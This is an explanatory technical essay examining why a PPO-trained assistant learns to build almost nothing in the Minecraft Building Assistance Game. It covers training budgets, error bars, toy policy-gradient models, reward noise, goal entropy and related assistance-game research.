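The hidden blueprint may not account for the whole difference between the builder and the assistant, because the builder also worked alone, so no partner's actions affected its reward, and it was trained with different settings. PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, had a constant weight of 0.03 for the builder. For the tuned assistant, this weight started at 3, a hundred times as high, and fell to 0.01 over the first 2 million steps. The builder also had a much stricter target for how far each update should move the policy.

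A cleaner comparison would train two PPO assistants with the same human model, settings and amount of play, but show the blueprint to only one. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report this experiment. If the assistant with the blueprint also did badly, the shared reward or the training settings would be the more likely cause. If it did well, there would be much stronger evidence that hiding the goal caused the other assistant's poor performance.

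### Did the assistant get enough training?

The builder also trained for many more steps. The paper's lists of training settings don't include total steps, so the totals here are the number of rounds multiplied by the number of parallel games and the steps per game in each round. The last column describes AssistanceZero, the planning method that later built 27% of the house with the same human model.

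| | PPO assistant | PPO builder | AssistanceZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 300 | 100 | 500 |
| Parallel games | 256 | 640 | 256 |
| Steps per game in each round | 64 | 500 | 64 |
| Total steps of play | 4.9 million | 32 million | 8.2 million |
| Equivalent in full 1,500-step episodes | about 3,300 | about 21,300 | about 5,500 |
| Steps processed in training, with repeats | 14.7 million | 96 million | 32.8 million |

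The PPO builder trained for about 6.5 times as many steps as the PPO assistant, even though building from a visible blueprint looks like the easier job. The builder reached the assistant's total of 4.9 million steps after about 15 of its 100 rounds. Its score at that point would make a much fairer comparison with the assistant, but the paper reports only the builder's final score.

The assistant may also have met each training house only once or twice on average during its 4.9 million training steps. The human model rarely completes a house within the time limit, so most episodes probably run to that limit, which gives around 3,300 episodes in total across up to 2,586 houses.

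AssistanceZero trained on about 1.7 times as many steps of play as the PPO assistant. That difference alone seems too small to explain the gap between 27% and nearly nothing, but the two also differed in how much computation they used per step. Before each action in training, AssistanceZero runs 100 simulations of what might happen next, and each normally requires another evaluation of its network. Over 8.2 million steps, that comes to roughly 800 million simulations. PPO evaluates its network about once per step while collecting play. With equal computing time, PPO could have trained for far more steps than it did.

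The released AssistanceZero model may have trained for longer than the paper reports. The documentation for *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* loads a saved network numbered 2000, whereas the paper lists 500 training rounds. If the number counts rounds of the same size, the released assistant trained for about 33 million steps, four times the published figure. The documentation doesn't explain the number, so it could count something else.

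The experiment shows that PPO fails with about 5 million steps of play, but not what it would do with the builder's 32 million. Laidlaw and colleagues write that the policy "converges to building little to nothing", which suggests that it had stopped improving. If so, another 27 million steps with the same settings might have changed little. But they publish no learning curves, so readers can't check whether the assistant's score had been flat for millions of steps or had just begun to rise.

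### How reliable are the numbers?

Laidlaw and colleagues don't define the ± in their main results, but it may be statistical error across episodes. Their appendix reports a separate set of AssistanceZero tests with error bars about three times as wide: ±3.2 instead of ±0.9 for the overall goal %, ±9 instead of ±3 for human actions, and ±4.6 instead of ±1.5 for the assistant goal %. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so using 100 episodes instead of 1,000 should widen the error bars by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. This explanation is plausible because the researchers used 100 episodes for some of their other tests.

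If that interpretation is right, the ± shows how much the result might change if one tested the same trained assistant on another random set of episodes, but not if one trained the assistant again. Reinforcement learning starts from random network weights and learns from random play, so two runs with identical settings can produce quite different policies. Researchers usually deal with this by repeating the training with several random seeds, the numbers that determine those random choices. The paper doesn't give the number of seeds or training runs behind each PPO score.

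An assistant without memory, trained only on the reward from its own actions, appears twice in the paper with what look like the same settings but different scores. It builds 3.5 ± 0.7% of the house in the main results and 0.0 ± 0.0% in the appendix. These may be two training runs that turned out differently, or the settings may differ in a way the paper doesn't list. If they are two runs with the same settings, chance in training can change the score by 3.5 percentage points, which is more than the 2.2-point gap between the plain assistants with and without memory. The evidence that memory hurts PPO is therefore weak.

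The general failure is much better supported. The appendix lists ten more PPO assistants, all trained with the shared reward but with changes to the memory, the entropy bonus and other parts of the training. They scored between −4.2% and 0.3%, which a single unlucky run can't explain. But the results aren't fully independent, because one group trained all the assistants with the same code and human model, and presumably with a similar amount of play.

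### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the PPO result. An earlier workshop paper, *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2024), also reported that AssistanceZero outperformed model-free reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes PPO, but it was by the same eight researchers and about the same project.

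Gensyn has taken up the benchmark's code, and PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists MBAG among the company's packages. *Introducing BlockAssist* presents Gensyn's Minecraft assistant, which learns from the actions of the person playing with it and which the company describes as an early demonstration of "assistance learning". Running BlockAssist doesn't test whether PPO would fail again.

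The closest parallel in another setting is *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), which also uses PPO to train assistants alongside simulated people with fixed policies. Its worlds are small grids and its episodes last 50 steps. A training run takes 1.25 million steps, or about three minutes on one modern graphics card, so running many seeds is easy. But navigating a small grid is so different from building an unseen house that we would learn little about MBAG from success there.

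Repeating the original experiment should be feasible, since the simulator and the houses are public. The documentation includes commands for training all eight human models, including the PPO builder, as well as AssistanceZero and two imitation-based assistants, but not for the PPO assistant. Anyone repeating that run would have to reconstruct the plain settings from the paper and choose the penalty for a block of the wrong type. With little extra effort, they could run several seeds for 32 million steps each and publish the learning curves.

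## Why does the assistant learn to do nothing?

PPO can build a house from a visible blueprint, so something about helping without one must make learning much harder. Laidlaw and colleagues offer an explanation, but as a belief and not as a tested result. They introduce it with "we believe" and return to it with "we hypothesize". They don't report how noisy PPO's gradient estimates were, or how often the assistant placed blocks early and late in training. Either would help to check the explanation, which combines four claims:

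- An untrained assistant's guesses are mostly wrong, so it learns early on to stop placing and breaking blocks.
- The shared reward includes points that the human earns, which the assistant can influence only indirectly.
- Even a sensible action sometimes costs a point, because the assistant doesn't know the goal.
- The assistant has to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time, from this one noisy number.

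With enough data, the noise from the human's points and from unlucky guesses averages out. But more data would only confirm the assistant's early lesson that it should place fewer blocks, because an assistant that guesses blindly does score better that way.

### Early guesses are mostly wrong

An untrained network acts almost at random. Suppose a house has 250 blocks, and the assistant places a block of a random material, out of nine, in a random cell, out of 1,100. The cell belongs to the house about 23% of the time, and the material is then right one time in nine, so about 2.5% of these blocks are correct. If a correct block earns a point and any other block loses one, the average reward is −0.95. If there is no penalty for a wrong material in the right cell, as in the paper's appendix, the average is about −0.75.

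Waiting earns zero reward and placing a block earns less than that on average, so PPO makes placing less likely. The assistant learns only from its own play, so as it places fewer blocks, it sees fewer of the correct placements it needs to learn when to place one.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes the general problem that "an incompetent agent will not generate much relevant training data". The researchers studied it in a task small enough to analyse exactly, with two situations, two actions and a reward of 1 for the action that matches the situation. The policy used one weight in both situations, so getting better at one could make it worse at the other. When training started from a low score, about a fifth of the runs had a period when progress almost stopped. These periods disappeared when the training data came from a policy that always acted at random,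 or when the researchers trained the policy directly on the right answers.

### A toy model

A small model shows how this could happen to an assistant. It is only an illustration and leaves out almost everything about Minecraft.

One of $K$ block types is correct, and the assistant can always tell which from the human's last block. The assistant earns 0 for waiting, +1 for placing a block of the correct type, and −1 for placing a block of any other type. The best policy is to always place a block of the same type as the human's last one. Can a policy gradient method find this policy from a random start?

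Let the policy have two adjustable weights. The weight $u$ sets the probability $q$ of placing a block at all, and $v$ sets the probability $c$ that a placed block copies the human's type:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad c = \frac{e^{v}}{e^{v} + K - 1}$$

When $v = 0$, all types are equally likely and $c = 1/K$. A placed block earns $c - (1-c) = 2c - 1$ on average, so the expected reward is

$$J = q(2c-1)$$

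A blind guess therefore earns $2/K - 1$, which is negative whenever there are more than two types. To get the gradient, we need only $dq/du = q(1-q)$ and $dc/dv = c(1-c)$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u} = q(1-q)(2c-1), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = 2q\,c(1-c)$$

Putting in the starting value $c = 1/K$ gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u} = q(1-q)\left(\frac{2}{K}-1\right), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = \frac{2q(K-1)}{K^2}$$

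The gradient on placing is negative, and the gradient on copying is positive. So the assistant learns to copy from the very beginning, but it also learns to stop placing blocks, and with many types it learns this much faster. For $q = 0.5$:

| Block types $K$ | Average reward of a blind guess | Gradient on placing | Gradient on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.80 | −0.200 | 0.090 |
| 40 | −0.95 | −0.238 | 0.024 |
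| 100 | −0.98 | −0.245 | 0.0099 |

(The row for $K = 40$ is there because a blind guess then does about as badly as the random block in the 250-block house.)

Placing increases expected reward only once $c$ exceeds one half. Until then, training lowers $q$, and because the gradient on copying has $q$ as a factor, copying improves more and more slowly. It isn't obvious from the starting gradients whether the assistant recovers.

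In fact we can work out the whole path. If both weights follow the exact gradient in very small steps, $u + e^u$ and $\frac{1}{2c(1-c)}$ both change at the rate $q(2c-1)$, so the difference between them never changes. The starting point, $u = 0$ and $c = 1/K$, fixes this difference. At the turning point, where $c = 1/2$, we get

$$u + e^u = 3 - \frac{K^2}{2(K-1)}$$

With 10 types, the probability of placing a block falls from 50% to 6.7% and then climbs, returning to 50% when the assistant copies correctly nine times out of ten. With 40 types, it falls to about one in 40 million before copying becomes worthwhile. An assistant with that probability would most likely not place a single block in the 4.9 million steps that the PPO assistant played. With 100 types, the probability falls as low as about $2 \times 10^{-21}$.

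The assistant almost stops placing long before it learns to copy. With 40 types, the probability of copying has risen only from 2.5% to 3.5% by the time the probability of placing has dropped to 1%. In theory the assistant still recovers, but no one would run the training long enough to see it. Larger batches wouldn't help, because this calculation already uses the exact gradient.

### What could keep the assistant trying?

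The toy model exaggerates the trap in one respect. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, a common optimizer that divides the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients. Without noise, $u$ and $v$ would move at about the same speed, even though one gradient is much larger. The probability of placing would fall only to $1/K$, or 2.5% for 40 types, before copying began to increase the reward. But Adam also includes noise when it measures the size of the gradients, so a weight with a weak signal and a lot of noise still moves slowly. Noise can therefore bring back much of the trap.

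PPO's entropy bonus should help too, because it rewards the policy for staying random. Suppose that the bonus has weight $\beta$ and that the assistant hasn't yet learned anything from the human's block. The policy with the highest reward, including the bonus, then places blocks

$$K e^{(2/K-1)/\beta}$$

times as often as it waits. With 10 types and $\beta = 3$, the tuned PPO assistant's starting value, it places a block 88% of the time. With the final value, 0.01, it practically never does. The assistant therefore has to learn to copy while the bonus is still large enough to keep it trying.

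In MBAG, the bonus made no visible difference when PPO used the shared reward. The paper's appendix has two pairs of assistants, all trained with two additional losses. Within each pair, the assistants differ only in whether they received the bonus. With memory, the scores were −0.3% with the bonus and 0.0% without it. Without memory, they were −3.0% and −2.6%, a difference smaller than the error bars. If the assistant failed only because it made too few attempts, the bonus should have helped.

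The toy model also makes the assistant's task easier than it is in MBAG. It has one weight for copying that works for every block type, so the relevance of the human's last block is built in. An MBAG network has to learn this from the grid. It also has to choose a cell and often walk to it, and the human's last block rarely determines what belongs there.

Another difference is that a player in MBAG can undo a mistake. If the assistant places a wrong block and breaks it on the next step, it loses 1 and then gains 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the net discounted loss is only $1 - 0.95 = 0.05$. Repeating this loses little reward and lets the policy stay random enough to collect the entropy bonus, which may be why some of the PPO assistants kept placing and breaking the same block. The assistant learns very little about the rest of the house this way.

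### How much noise does the human add?

The reward in MBAG is the sum of two parts, one from the human's action and one from the assistant's. PPO receives only the total, so the return after the assistant places a good block also includes any reward from the human's actions over the next steps.

Suppose that the human's rewards are independent from step to step, with variance $\sigma^2$. A reward that arrives $k$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so its variance is multiplied by $\gamma^{2k}$. The human's rewards therefore add

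$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

to the variance of the return. At $\gamma = 0.95$ this is about $10.3\sigma^2$, which means a standard deviation of $3.2\sigma$.

We can estimate $\sigma^2$ roughly from the published results. The human model places or breaks a block about 200 times in an episode of up to 1,500 steps, and earns +1 or −1 each time. If most of these actions are correct, the variance per step is about 0.12. The human model's rewards then add about 1.2 to the variance of the return, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.1, slightly more than the value of one correct block.

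This is much less noise than in the earlier example of the fifth block in a row. At this estimated noise level, training would need about eight instances, instead of roughly 660, to measure the value of that block to the same accuracy. Generalized advantage estimation reduces the noise further by shrinking the contribution of each later step by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ instead of $\gamma$. If $\lambda$ is also 0.95 and the value function correctly predicts the human's average reward, the variance falls from $10.3\sigma^2$ to $5.4\sigma^2$.

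The human's rewards could interfere with learning more than this suggests. They aren't independent, since someone building a wall earns several points in a row and then nothing while walking to the next one. If neighbouring steps had a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halved with each further step, the variance would be about 2.8 times as large. Also, no two situations in MBAG are quite the same, so the eight instances would have to be situations that the network already treats as alike. Even so, the human's rewards seem more likely to slow learning than to stop it on their own.

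Laidlaw and colleagues say that the task's length makes the noise worse. But discounting limits this effect. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of only 0.6%, so most of a 1,500-step episode has almost no influence on whether PPO reinforces a particular action.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, studied noise of this kind in general. One of their examples is a mobile phone network whose controller is rewarded for keeping users from suffering low bandwidth. Most of the variation in that reward comes from how many customers are using the network and where they are. To estimate the expected return of a policy to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, it is enough to run

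$$N \geq \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}$$

trials, where $G$ is the return. Doubling the variance doubles this number. The bound is for judging a fixed policy, but Dietterich and colleagues note that estimating a policy gradient is closely related.

They also prove that a designer can delete the uncontrolled part of the reward without changing which policy is best. The proof assumes that the agent's actions don't affect that part, but in MBAG the assistant's actions affect the points the human earns. If the assistant digs out the foundation, the human can't earn those points and starts on something else. Deleting the human's points would therefore change what the assistant is trained to do.

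It might not even reduce the noise. Write $G_H$ for the return from the human's rewards and $G_R$ for the return from the assistant's. Removing $G_H$ lowers the variance only if

$$\text{Var}(G_H) > -2\,\text{Cov}(G_H, G_R)$$

The covariance could be negative here, because each correct block the assistant places leaves one fewer for the human to place. This effect is probably small over the 20 or so steps that matter most at $\gamma = 0.95$, since the human usually has plenty of other blocks to place. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, which helped only a little.

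### The lazy agent

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe a similar "lazy agent" problem in teams of agents that share one reward. If one agent learns something useful first, another agent's clumsy attempts can get in the way and lower the team's reward, so training discourages the second agent from trying.

The paper gives the example of a two-player football team rewarded for goals. If one player has become the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the other shoots. The weaker player learns to avoid shooting, and so gets no practice.

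In one of their experiments, two agents collect objects from the far end of a small maze and bring them back. The team earns 3 points for picking up an object and 5 for delivering it. In the hardest version, a single narrow corridor connects the two ends, so an agent that wanders can block its partner. The lazy-agent problem appeared here when each agent had its own network weights. It went away when both used the same weights, which made whatever one agent learned available to the other.

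That remedy wouldn't work in MBAG, because the human sees the blueprint and the assistant doesn't, so they need different policies. The assistant is also in a worse position than the weak football player. Sunehag and colleagues' agents both start out incompetent, and either might improve first. The MBAG human is fixed and already knows how to build when the assistant's training begins, so the assistant is the weaker player from the first step.

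Sunehag and colleagues' agents see only a small area around themselves, so an agent may receive what the researchers call *spurious rewards*, which are points for something its partner did out of view. The MBAG assistant, by contrast, sees the whole grid and which player last changed each cell. A value function can use this to predict some of what the human is about to earn. It can't determine whether the human's next block will be correct, but most of the human model's blocks are.

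Sunehag and colleagues' main remedy is to train one value function per agent and require the values to add up to the team's value. In the maze task, each agent's value rose shortly before that agent delivered an object, but not before its partner did. The agents had learned to divide the credit even though the environment gave them only the total reward. The reward in MBAG is a sum of two parts, so the same idea might work there, but Laidlaw and colleagues don't report trying it.

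### Sensible actions that lose a point

An assistant that knew everything about houses would still make mistakes, because several houses are usually consistent with what the human has built so far. Placing a block that has probability $p$ of being right earns an average reward of $2p - 1$, with variance $4p(1-p)$.

The fifth block in the row had $p = 8/9$. The assistant can easily learn that placing such a block is a good idea, because the average reward, 0.78, is larger than the standard deviation, 0.63. With $p = 0.6$, placing the block is still better than waiting, but the average reward is only 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.98. The table gives the number of instances needed to reduce the uncertainty to half of the average reward. The last column adds the human's noise, which has a variance of 1.2.

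| Chance that the block is right | Average reward | Instances, own reward only | Instances, with the human's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/9 | 0.78 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 96 | about 220 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 396 | about 880 |

The assistant therefore needs far more data to learn that a slightly favourable action is worth taking. With too little data, it would probably learn to act only when almost certain, and would miss many chances to help.

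Still, this can't explain why an assistant would do nothing at all. The average reward of a sensible action is positive, so PPO makes it more likely in the long run. In MBAG, an assistant that understands houses well could usually place some blocks with confidence, such as the next one in a half-finished floor. The PPO assistants didn't reliably place even these, which suggests that they never learned to make sensible guesses.

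### Learning to predict and to act at once

To reach that stage, the assistant needs to learn to predict the house from the blocks the human places. PPO trains this ability only indirectly, through the extra reward the assistant earns when better predictions lead to better placements.

The toy model shows how weak this signal is. Suppose that training told the assistant the right type after each of the human's blocks, and adjusted $v$ to make that type more probable, whether or not the assistant placed anything. The usual way is to increase $\log c$, and its gradient is

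$$\frac{d \log c}{dv} = 1 - c$$

The policy gradient is the direct gradient multiplied by $2qc$. With 10 types and $q = 0.5$, the direct gradient at the start is 0.9 and the policy gradient is 0.09. With 100 types, they are 0.99 and 0.0099. The direct gradient doesn't contain $q$, so an assistant that had stopped placing blocks would keep learning what the human's blocks mean. Schaul and colleagues found the same difference in their two-situation task. If $p$ is the probability of the right action, the learning signal is proportional to $p(1-p)$ for a policy gradient, and to $1-p$ when training supplies the right answer. The extra factor $p$ makes learning almost stop when performance is poor.

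So reading the human's blocks correctly and acting on them each help the assistant only if it also does the other. In *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found a similar circular dependence in *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Their agent explores a new task for one episode, then tries to earn reward in later ones. They compare the agent to a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Finding the ingredients is useful only if the robot can cook, but it can't learn to cook until it finds them.

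The paper's simplest example has only two decisions. In the first episode, one action reveals which task the agent is facing, and the others reveal nothing. In the next episode, one action earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, and the task determines which action earns the reward. At first, the agent doesn't know how to use the information, so the revealing action seems worthless. If the agent takes the action that looks best but tries a random one with probability $\epsilon$, it chooses the revealing action only about once every $A/\epsilon$ episodes, where $A$ is the number of actions. With 8 actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is once every 80 episodes. The agent therefore gets very little practice at using what the action reveals, so the action continues to look worthless.

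Liu and colleagues also tested larger tasks. In one, an agent in a grid has 20 steps to reach one of four places. Coloured buses can take it close to these places, but their destinations change from task to task. After a million steps of training, two methods that used the same reward to learn both how to explore and how to use what they found did no better than an agent that doesn't explore. They hadn't learned to try the buses, so they just walked.

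Their own method, DREAM, separates the two kinds of learning. During training, the agent is first given the identity of the task, so it can learn how to act with full information. A second policy then learns to gather the information that the first one uses, with a reward for how much each step reveals. DREAM reached the best possible score in the bus task. In MBAG, the equivalent of the first stage would be to train the assistant with the blueprint visible. PPO does well in that setting when the agent builds alone.

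Liu and colleagues' agent, however, must choose to look for information, whereas in MBAG the human provides most of it just by building. The assistant mainly has to learn what that information means. It could find out more by placing a block and seeing whether the human removes it. But it loses a point for each wrong block, while exploring in the two-decision example carries no penalty, so giving up is even more attractive in MBAG.

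Laidlaw and colleagues added a loss to some of the PPO assistants that trained the network to predict the blueprint directly, but it did not help. This suggests that the weak signal for prediction is not the only obstacle. A network that predicts the house well still has to learn from reward that it should place the blocks it predicts, and by then PPO may already have taught it to leave blocks alone.

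## Is the number of goals really the cause?

The goal in MBAG could be any of about $10^{400}$ houses, but none of the four claims in Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation of PPO's failure refers directly to that number. Even if the dataset held only two houses, an untrained assistant's random blocks would still be mostly wrong, and PPO would still start by discouraging them. AssistanceZero built 27% of the house with the same goals and the same human model, so the number of goals doesn't make helping impossible. It could still be why PPO fails, and one way to find out is to look at games that share some of MBAG's difficulties but not all of them.

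### Partners and hidden information

Laidlaw and colleagues chose PPO because it had a good record on related problems. They cite *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2022), whose test games include Hanabi, a card game in which the players share one score and each sees everyone's cards except their own. They also cite OpenAI's work on Dota 2, a video game for teams of five. PPO worked in both games even though an agent's success depends partly on partners it can't control, so a shared score doesn't by itself stop PPO from learning.

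Hanabi also has a lot of hidden information, since its 50 cards, some of them identical, can be in about $10^{56}$ different orders. PPO can handle this because a good move depends on only a few of those cards. But Hanabi is only partly comparable to MBAG, because everyone in Hanabi knows the goal, the rules let players share information through hints, and the agents can learn together what a hint means. The Dota 2 agents also had far more training than the MBAG assistant, which had 4.9 million steps.

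On hidden information in general, Laidlaw and colleagues cite *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2022). This is weaker evidence about PPO, because model-free reinforcement learning includes many other methods, and a method that succeeds on many POMDPs can still fail on others.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) is closer to MBAG because it includes a simulated human who needs help. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs. The human picks a machine and gradually learns from the payoffs which one is best. The assistant sees the human's choices but not the payoffs, and decides which machine to play. The researchers trained a recurrent network by policy optimization for each of several simulated humans. In 100,000 test runs, the assistants improved the results of all four humans who learned suboptimally.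 An assistant that wrongly assumed the human already knew the best machine and only made random mistakes could do worse than no assistant.

If a payoff rate can be any number between 0 and 1, as in the usual version of the problem, this game has infinitely many possible goals. Training succeeded anyway, presumably because the assistant only needs to find out which of a few machines is best.

### Assistance games with few goals

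Laidlaw and colleagues contrast MBAG with small assistance games, including those in the work of Malik and colleagues and in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2020). But at least one earlier game had far more than ten goals. Fern and colleagues tested an assistant that helps a computer user reach one of 226 folders by offering three shortcuts after every click.

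Their assistants used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal, then chose an action with a rule of thumb or a short simulation, rather than learning from reward alone. In a cooking game with eight recipes, twelve people needed about 64% fewer actions with the better of two such assistants. In the folder task, a simulated user needed an average of 1.23 clicks for each of 810 recorded requests to open or save a file, compared with 1.37 with an earlier folder predictor.

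| Task | Possible goals | How the assistant chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8 recipes | Bayes' rule and short simulations |
| Finding a folder | 226 folders | Bayes' rule and short simulations |
| Slot machines | Infinitely many, if payoff rates can take any value | Recurrent network trained by policy optimization |
| MBAG | About $10^{400}$ houses | Network trained with PPO, or AssistanceZero |

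These games don't show that the number of goals determines whether an assistant succeeds, because they differ in other ways too. The cooking and folder assistants had a list of the goals and a model of the user, so they never had to learn from reward what the user's actions meant. MBAG also has much longer episodes and many more actions. PPO can handle both when it sees the blueprint, but they may be harder to handle when the goal is hidden.

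### How uncertain is the assistant?

A better measure than the number of goals is the *entropy* of the goal distribution, which takes into account how likely each goal is:

$$H = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta) \log_2 p(\theta)$$

Entropy is measured in bits. If people are equally likely to want either of two houses, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If there are a million possible houses, but people want one of them 99% of the time and each of the others equally often, the entropy is only 0.28 bits. An assistant that always expects the popular house will be right 99% of the time.

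The human's actions reduce the entropy further. In the earlier example, the builder wanted either a hut or a hall, and the assistant started with 1 bit of uncertainty. A fourth block in the row raised the probability of the hall to 8/9, leaving 0.50 bits. If the builder lays no fourth block, that is evidence for the hut, but it is weaker than the evidence a fourth block gives for the hall. The average remaining uncertainty over both cases is 0.60 bits.

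Fern and colleagues proved that entropy limits the number of mistakes in a restricted kind of assistance game, in which the assistant proposes the human's next action. If the action suits the goal, the human takes it and both earn a point. Otherwise, the human does something else and neither loses anything. The assistant tracks which goals fit everything the human has done, and always proposes the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probabilities.

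Each time the human rejects a proposal, the assistant can rule out goals with at least half of the remaining probability. After $n$ rejections, the goals still in play therefore have a total initial probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal $\theta$ is always among them, so

$$p(\theta) \leq 2^{-n}, \quad \text{which means} \quad n \leq \log_2 \frac{1}{p(\theta)}$$

The average of the right-hand side over all goals is the entropy, so the assistant makes at most $H$ wrong proposals on average.

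If all $10^{400}$ houses were equally likely, the limit would be 1,329 wrong proposals, which is uninformative because a house takes only about 250 place and break actions. The limit is 23 for the toy family of 9.2 million huts and 11 for the 2,586 houses in the original collection. An assistant that knew the distribution could therefore propose most of the blocks correctly, even with millions of possible houses.

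The limit can't be improved much in general. Fern and colleagues describe a game in which the human takes one of two branches at every step, and all the destinations are equally likely. With 1,024 destinations there are ten steps, and any assistant guesses wrong at five of them on average.

MBAG breaks some of the theorem's assumptions. A wrong block lowers the score by a point and stays until somebody removes it. The human model also sometimes makes mistakes, so the assistant can't safely rule out a goal because of a single action. The theorem also assumes that the assistant can already work out which goals fit the evidence. It limits the mistakes such an assistant makes, but not how long a network trained with PPO takes to learn this skill.

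### When two goals are too many

Low entropy doesn't guarantee that helping is easy. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot build one of two shapes from a few blocks. They have already stacked two blocks. The next block has to go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B.

Suppose that the human wants A and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the human acts as if alone gives this action a probability of 1 under A and 1/2 under B. If it believed in A with probability $b$ beforehand, it now believes in A with probability

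$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b = 0.2$, this is only 1/3. The robot still assigns B a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human had put the block on top instead, A would also have been impossible. The human can't correct this robot, even though there are only two goals and the initial entropy is just 0.72 bits.

The paper's remedy is a robot that expects the human to choose blocks with the robot in mind. Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, where the robot couldn't misread it, so the robot infers A from a block at the side. The paper proves that, in a certain class of games, one such action is enough to identify the goal. The uncertainty left after an action therefore depends on how the assistant interprets the action as well as on the number of goals.

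Goals can also overlap. A million possible houses might be identical except for twenty optional decorations. The entropy is then about 20 bits, but the assistant can safely build everything else before the human places a block. If there are instead two equally likely houses at opposite ends of the box, the entropy is only 1 bit, but any block the assistant places before the human starts is as likely to be wrong as right. Uncertainty about the next few blocks therefore matters more than uncertainty about the whole house when the assistant is deciding what to build next.

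### How much does one goal teach about another?

Two sets of goals can be equally numerous and equally uncertain, and still differ in how easy they are to learn. The toy model of the assistant that learned to copy the human's last block shows this. It had a single weight $v$ for copying, so practice with stone also made it better with wood. Suppose instead that each of the $K$ block types has its own copying weight, and that the human uses all types equally often. Each weight then gets only $1/K$ of the practice, and its gradient becomes

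$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v_i} = \frac{1}{K} \cdot 2q\,c(1-c)$$

The gradient on placing stays the same, because a block of any type teaches the assistant that placing blocks loses points. The path through training follows from the same calculation as before. When copying finally becomes worthwhile, at $c = 1/2$, we have

$$u + e^u = 1 + K\left(2 - \frac{K^2}{2(K-1)}\right)$$

With 10 types, the probability of placing a block fell to 6.7% and then recovered when the assistant had one shared weight, but it falls to about $10^{-15}$ when the assistant has separate weights. Both cases have the same number of goals and the same entropy, which is 3.3 bits before the human's block and zero after it. In practice, only the assistant with separate weights would stop placing blocks for good.

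An MBAG network falls between these extremes. It applies the same convolution weights everywhere in the box, so what it learns about a wall at one end can carry over to the other. But the basic design doesn't make what it learns about stone carry over to wood. Laidlaw and colleagues addressed this when training the imitation-based human model by randomly swapping the materials in the recorded examples. This reduced the model's prediction error on people building alone, measured as cross entropy, from 2.41 to 1.89.

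More goals can even help. Laidlaw and colleagues found that AssistanceZero's goal predictor tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. Training on a wider variety of houses makes them harder to memorize, so the network is more likely to learn what they have in common.

### Why exact planning is hard even with few goals

Computer scientists have long known that finding the best policy for a POMDP is intractable in general. Fern and colleagues proved that assistance games can be intractable even when the number of goals isn't enormous.

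The proof turns a known hard problem into an assistance game. In the original problem, two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. The formula is made of clauses, and the problem is to decide whether one player can make every clause true whatever the other does. In the assistance game, the assistant chooses the values of its variables, and the human sets the others by tossing a coin. The hidden goal is one of the clauses, and the assistant earns a point if that clause is true at the end. Since the assistant doesn't know which clause counts, it can be certain of the point only if it can make all of them true however the coin lands.

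A formula with 100 clauses gives a game with only 100 goals. But if the human tosses 50 coins, the coins can fall in about $10^{15}$ ways, and the assistant may need a different plan for each. The difficulty comes from the number of possible histories. Even a short list of goals can require an impractically long plan if the human's actions reveal nothing until the end.

The restricted game with proposals is also PSPACE-complete when the world is random. The simple rule for choosing proposals still keeps the average number of mistakes below the entropy, so an assistant can be very useful without being optimal.

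### The 2026 theorems

In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published the first provably efficient learning algorithms for their repeated game, in which the human acts once and the assistant replies once per round. The game has $T$ rounds, $N$ possible preferences, $M_H$ human actions and $M_A$ assistant actions, and each round's reward is between 0 and 1. The preference can change from round to round, but not in response to what the human or the assistant does.

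The researchers compare the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies. Their algorithms guarantee at least $1 - 1/e$ of that total, or about 63%, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round. The shortfall grows roughly as

$$M_H^{5/4}\, M_A^{3/4}\, T^{3/4}$$

so 10,000 times as many rounds reduce the shortfall per round by a factor of ten. If the players agree in advance on a code that the human can use to announce a new assistant policy, the total shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T}$.

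The algorithms only need to choose the assistant's reply to each human action, rather than search through every pair of policies. Once those replies are fixed, the human can easily pick the best action for any preference. A new reply adds less value when the existing replies already satisfy more preferences. Problems with such diminishing returns are called *submodular* and have efficient approximate solutions.

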